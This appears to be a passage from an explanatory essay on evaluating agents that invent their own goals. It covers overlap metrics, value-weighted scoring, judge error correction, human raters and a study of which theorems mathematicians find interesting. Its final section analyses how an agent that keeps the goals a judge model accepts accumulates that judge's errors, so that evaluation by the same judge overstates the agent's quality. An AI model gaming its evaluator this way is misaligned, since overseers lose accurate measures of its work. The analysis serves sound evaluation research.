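Input entropy, information gain and empowerment all correlated more strongly with human similarity than with reward. Input entropy and information gain also predicted human similarity better than reward did, while empowerment predicted it about as well as reward. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent trained to score points, the game's one official goal, earned about five times as much reward per step as the random agent but was only half as similar to people.

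These results are a few years old and come from simple measures. The agent that did nothing scored lowest on every measure, which by itself raises the correlations. Matusch and colleagues don't know what instructions the human players received, so the players may have focused on the score more than they would have in free play.

The overlap formula also penalizes autotelic agents for doing more than people do. Suppose the human recordings contain 100 distinct images. An agent that sees all of them and 900 others scores 100/1,000, or 10%, while an agent that sees 50 of them and nothing else scores 50%. In Breakout, no agent scored above 3.5%, probably in part because each agent played for 100 million frames and the human recordings had only about 250,000. If the same formula were applied to goals, the score would fall whenever the agent learned a valuable goal that nobody in the recordings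 had pursued. Measuring the share of human goals H that the agent has learned, |L ∩ H| / |H|, avoids this penalty. But learning new goals doesn't raise that score either, because H is a fixed list like C.

### Scoring behaviour against stated values

Another way to assess an agent without a list of goals is to list the values that its behaviour should serve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built an agent called ValuePlanner for a simulated home. They describe its motives with seven values adapted from a psychological theory of human values, including achievement, stimulation and "stewardship", which covers looking after the home. The agent's persona is a list of weights **w**, one for each value. If Δ**V**ₜ lists how much each value gains at step *t*, the total for a trajectory τ is

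ΔV(τ) = Σₜ **w** · Δ**V**ₜ

As a hypothetical example, if tidying a room raises stewardship by 5, it adds 4 to the total of a persona that weights stewardship at 0.8, but only 1 if the weight is 0.2. The researchers also measure how well the agent's behaviour fits its persona and how varied its actions are.

Their scoring gives diminishing credit for similar actions, so cleaning an already clean table soon earns nothing, while cleaning a second table still counts. Unlike a check score, it can therefore distinguish a useful action from a pointless repeat. No one has to anticipate tidying as a goal, as long as the scoring includes a value that tidying serves.

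But someone still has to choose the values. The theory has ten, and the researchers left out power, tradition and universalism because they saw no natural place for them in the daily life of an agent that lives alone. Without tradition, an agent that invented a household ritual might get little credit for it. The evaluation also risks being circular, because ValuePlanner plans its actions to maximise the same weighted total that the evaluation measures. This gives it an advantage over agents built for something else, just as the kitchen agent had an advantage from training on the 69 test goals.

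### Judging a sample of the agent's own goals

The most complete omission from a check score is precision, the share of an agent's goals that are worth having. A tester can estimate it by drawing goals at random from the agent's own list and asking a judge whether each is worthwhile. This is possible because the agent's goals are listed, whereas no such list exists for all valuable goals. Colas and colleagues drew samples of 200 goals this way to find out how many of its goals an agent could achieve, and a tester could use the same samples to estimate how many are worth achieving.

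Suppose the judge calls 80% of a sample of 200 worthwhile but makes mistakes. If it rejects a share *m* of the worthwhile goals and accepts a share *f* of the pointless ones, and the true precision is *p*, it will on average accept a share

a = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Solving for *p* gives p = (a − f)/(1 − m − f). If both error rates are 9%, the corrected share is (0.80 − 0.09)/0.82, or about 87%. The judge accepted too few goals overall because worthwhile goals far outnumbered pointless ones, so it wrongly rejected more goals than it wrongly accepted.

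The sample adds some uncertainty. The standard error of the 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 5.5 points. Dividing that margin by 0.82 raises it to about 7 points, so the true share is probably between 80% and 93%.

However, the 9% comes from the language model that judged whether LMA3 had *achieved* its goals. Nobody measured how often it would misjudge whether a goal was *worth* achieving, which is harder to judge. Even for achievement, the true rates could be from about 4% to 20%. The table shows how much this range matters when the judge accepts 80% of the sample.

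| Worthwhile goals rejected | Pointless goals accepted | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 83% |
| 9% | 9% | 87% |
| 4% | 20% | 79% |
| 20% | 20% | 100% |

A larger sample wouldn't remove this uncertainty. After 200 goals, the tester would do better to spend any remaining effort measuring the judge's errors.

A rough judge can still detect large differences. In the toy example, a judge with 9% error rates would accept about 91% of the broad agent's goals and 17% of the cluttered agent's. Adding a measure of variety also distinguishes the narrow agent. Suppose each valuable goal is of a different kind, and the cluttered agent's 90 pointless goals are all of one kind. The table adds a fourth, "scattered" agent, whose 90 pointless goals are all of different kinds.

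| Agent | Check score | Diversity of goals (D¹) | Goals the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100% | 10 | 91% |
| Broad | 100% | 100 | 91% |
| Cluttered | 100% | 1.7 | 17% |
| Scattered | 100% | 100 | 17% |

Only the broad agent does well on everything. Identifying it takes both the diversity measure and the judge, because the scattered agent also scores well on diversity and the narrow agent also scores well with the judge.

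Sampling an agent's own goals doesn't show which valuable goals it has missed. To find those, a tester needs goals from another source, such as other agents. Colas and colleagues also tested each kitchen agent on goals that only other agents had discovered. No designer had to think of these goals. But LMA3 and its reduced versions all relied on the same language model, so they may all have missed the same goals. Some of the goals they found were also probably pointless, though the tester could have the judge remove those before the test.

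### People as judges

People are the obvious judges of what is worthwhile for people, and researchers already use them when they can't write a reliable check. Hartmann and Koller list how researchers score agents on various tasks. For MineRL, a set of Minecraft tasks that includes the BASALT competition's building tasks, people compare agents' attempts with one another. For one set of image-editing tasks, people decide whether each result is correct.

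People often find it easier to compare two attempts than to judge one on its own. Someone who can't define a good waterfall may still see which of two is better. But comparisons only produce a ranking, and the best of ten agents may still be poor. Whether people compare attempts or judge them singly, they are judging attempts at a goal that someone else has set. An autotelic agent sets its own goals, so to evaluate it, a tester would have to show people samples of two agents' goals and ask which set they would prefer an agent to learn.

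Human judgment is slow. Three people who each spend a minute on each of 200 goals need ten hours in total, and they have to repeat the work for every new version of the agent. At the prices the kitchen researchers paid in 2023, a language model could judge the same goals for less than two dollars.

People also disagree, as the raters of the invented bedroom games did. The correction above assumes that each goal is either worthwhile or pointless and that a judge who says otherwise is wrong. If half the raters value a goal and half don't, it isn't clear that either half is wrong. The tester can then report how many raters found each goal worthwhile, and should choose raters who resemble the people the agent is meant to serve.

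Because of the cost, some researchers train a model to do the scoring. MineDojo, another collection of Minecraft tasks, includes creative ones with no simple definition of success, and Hartmann and Koller list a fine-tuned model as MineDojo's evaluation method. Colas and colleagues considered the model too limited for an agent like theirs because it could reward only a narrow range of short-term goals. A scoring model is least reliable on goals unlike those it was trained on, which are the goals an autotelic agent is supposed to discover.

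### How well a language model predicts people's choices

Mathematicians regularly single out some theorems as more important than others, so mathematics offers a large record of what people find worthwhile. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Silvère Gangloff compared several measures of interest with choices recorded in Mathlib, the main library of theorems for Lean. Mathlib's contributors mark the main results of each file, maintain lists of important theorems and name some theorems.

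Each measure ranked pairs of theorems, both from the same field, of which mathematicians had singled out only one. The table shows how often each measure ranked that theorem higher. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

| Measure | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much later theorems use it | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Length of proof relative to statement | 69% | 67% | 69% |
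| Length of the chain of results it rests on | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| A language model's rating of the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Combination of features known once it is proved | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| The combination and the language model | 81% | 87% | 84% |

No single feature did as well as the combination, which is a reason not to follow the common practice of giving a discovery system one simple measure of interest. The language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 2024, did almost as well as the combination, although Gangloff had fitted only the combination to mathematicians' choices. When the model was also given the proofs, it matched the combination on main results and named theorems and did better on the lists. Gangloff attributes its lead on the lists to what it had learned about which results people teach and survey. The model also did slightly better on research papers published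 after its release than on older ones, so its success wasn't just due to memorizing which theorems had become well known.

On statements alone, the model still disagreed with mathematicians on about a fifth to a quarter of the pairs. Not all of these disagreements are errors, because a theorem may be interesting even if nobody has put it on a list. A wrong ranking also differs from a wrong yes-or-no judgment. But the result suggests that a tester shouldn't assume an error rate as low as 9% for judgments about what people value.

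The judge model was weaker at choosing between similar theorems. Gangloff took 1,467 theorems that people had singled out and had a language model write dull variants of each, such as a special case or a weaker version. With the trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the original theorem first in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% for guessing. Judging an agent's goals poses the same kind of problem, because many are as similar as collecting six pieces of wood and collecting seven, and perhaps one of them is worth having.

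New definitions were even harder to assess. The judge was right in 55% of pairs, barely better than chance. Later use was the best measure for definitions, at 68%, though it was the weakest for theorems. Gangloff concludes that people value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible, and suggests that an exploring system keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. The same policy would suit goals that mainly serve other goals. For example, a judge who read about the mid-jump throw on the island before any agent had used it might well have considered it a waste of time.

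### Shared taste and shared bias

The mathematicians largely shared the same preferences. Gangloff gave each group of people its own weights for the features, then replaced them with one common set. The common weights kept between 91% and 99% of the groups' predictive power above chance. Individual authors' tastes differed in stable ways, but these differences were small by comparison. If people agreed as closely about the goals of household agents, a small panel could represent a large population fairly well, but the disagreement over the bedroom games suggests that people may not agree that closely.

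Agreement doesn't show that a judgment is correct. As Gangloff points out, people from one culture may agree because they have learned to value the same things. He therefore repeated the test on two theorem libraries written by other communities. In both libraries, the common weights predicted theorems named after people but failed for elementary results with other names, such as the commutative law.

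Language models may share biases in the same way. Gangloff's two judge models, from different companies, agreed closely. If two models learned from much of the same text, they are likely to share some mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A tester can find such mistakes only by comparing the models' judgments with people's, preferably on goals unlike those usually found in text about human life.

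### When the agent selects goals the judge accepts

A judge can be accurate on a random sample of goals and still do badly on goals selected because it accepts them. OMNI's filter and the Guide in the theorem experiment both used language models as judges during training, and both were useful. But the more an agent depends on a judge's approval, the more wrongly accepted goals it ends up with.

Suppose only 10% of the goals an agent thinks of are worthwhile, and it keeps the ones a judge accepts. The judge is wrong about 9% of worthwhile goals and 9% of pointless ones. Of every 1,000 candidates, it accepts 91 of the 100 worthwhile goals and 81 of the 900 pointless ones. Almost half of the goals the agent keeps are pointless (81 of 172), even though the judge is right 91% of the time.

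If the tester uses the same judge to evaluate the agent, and the judge's answers don't change, the judge will accept every goal. The correction formula then gives a precision of (1 − 0.09)/0.82, or 111%. Precision can't exceed 100%, so the 9% error rate no longer applies to these goals.

A different judge with the same error rates but independent mistakes would accept about 52% of the goals, and the formula would then give the true precision, 53%. If the new judge shared many of the first one's mistakes, the estimate would be too high, but it might not reach an impossible value that would alert the tester. People judging 50 randomly chosen goals from the agent would find about 23 pointless ones, so even a small human sample would reveal the problem.
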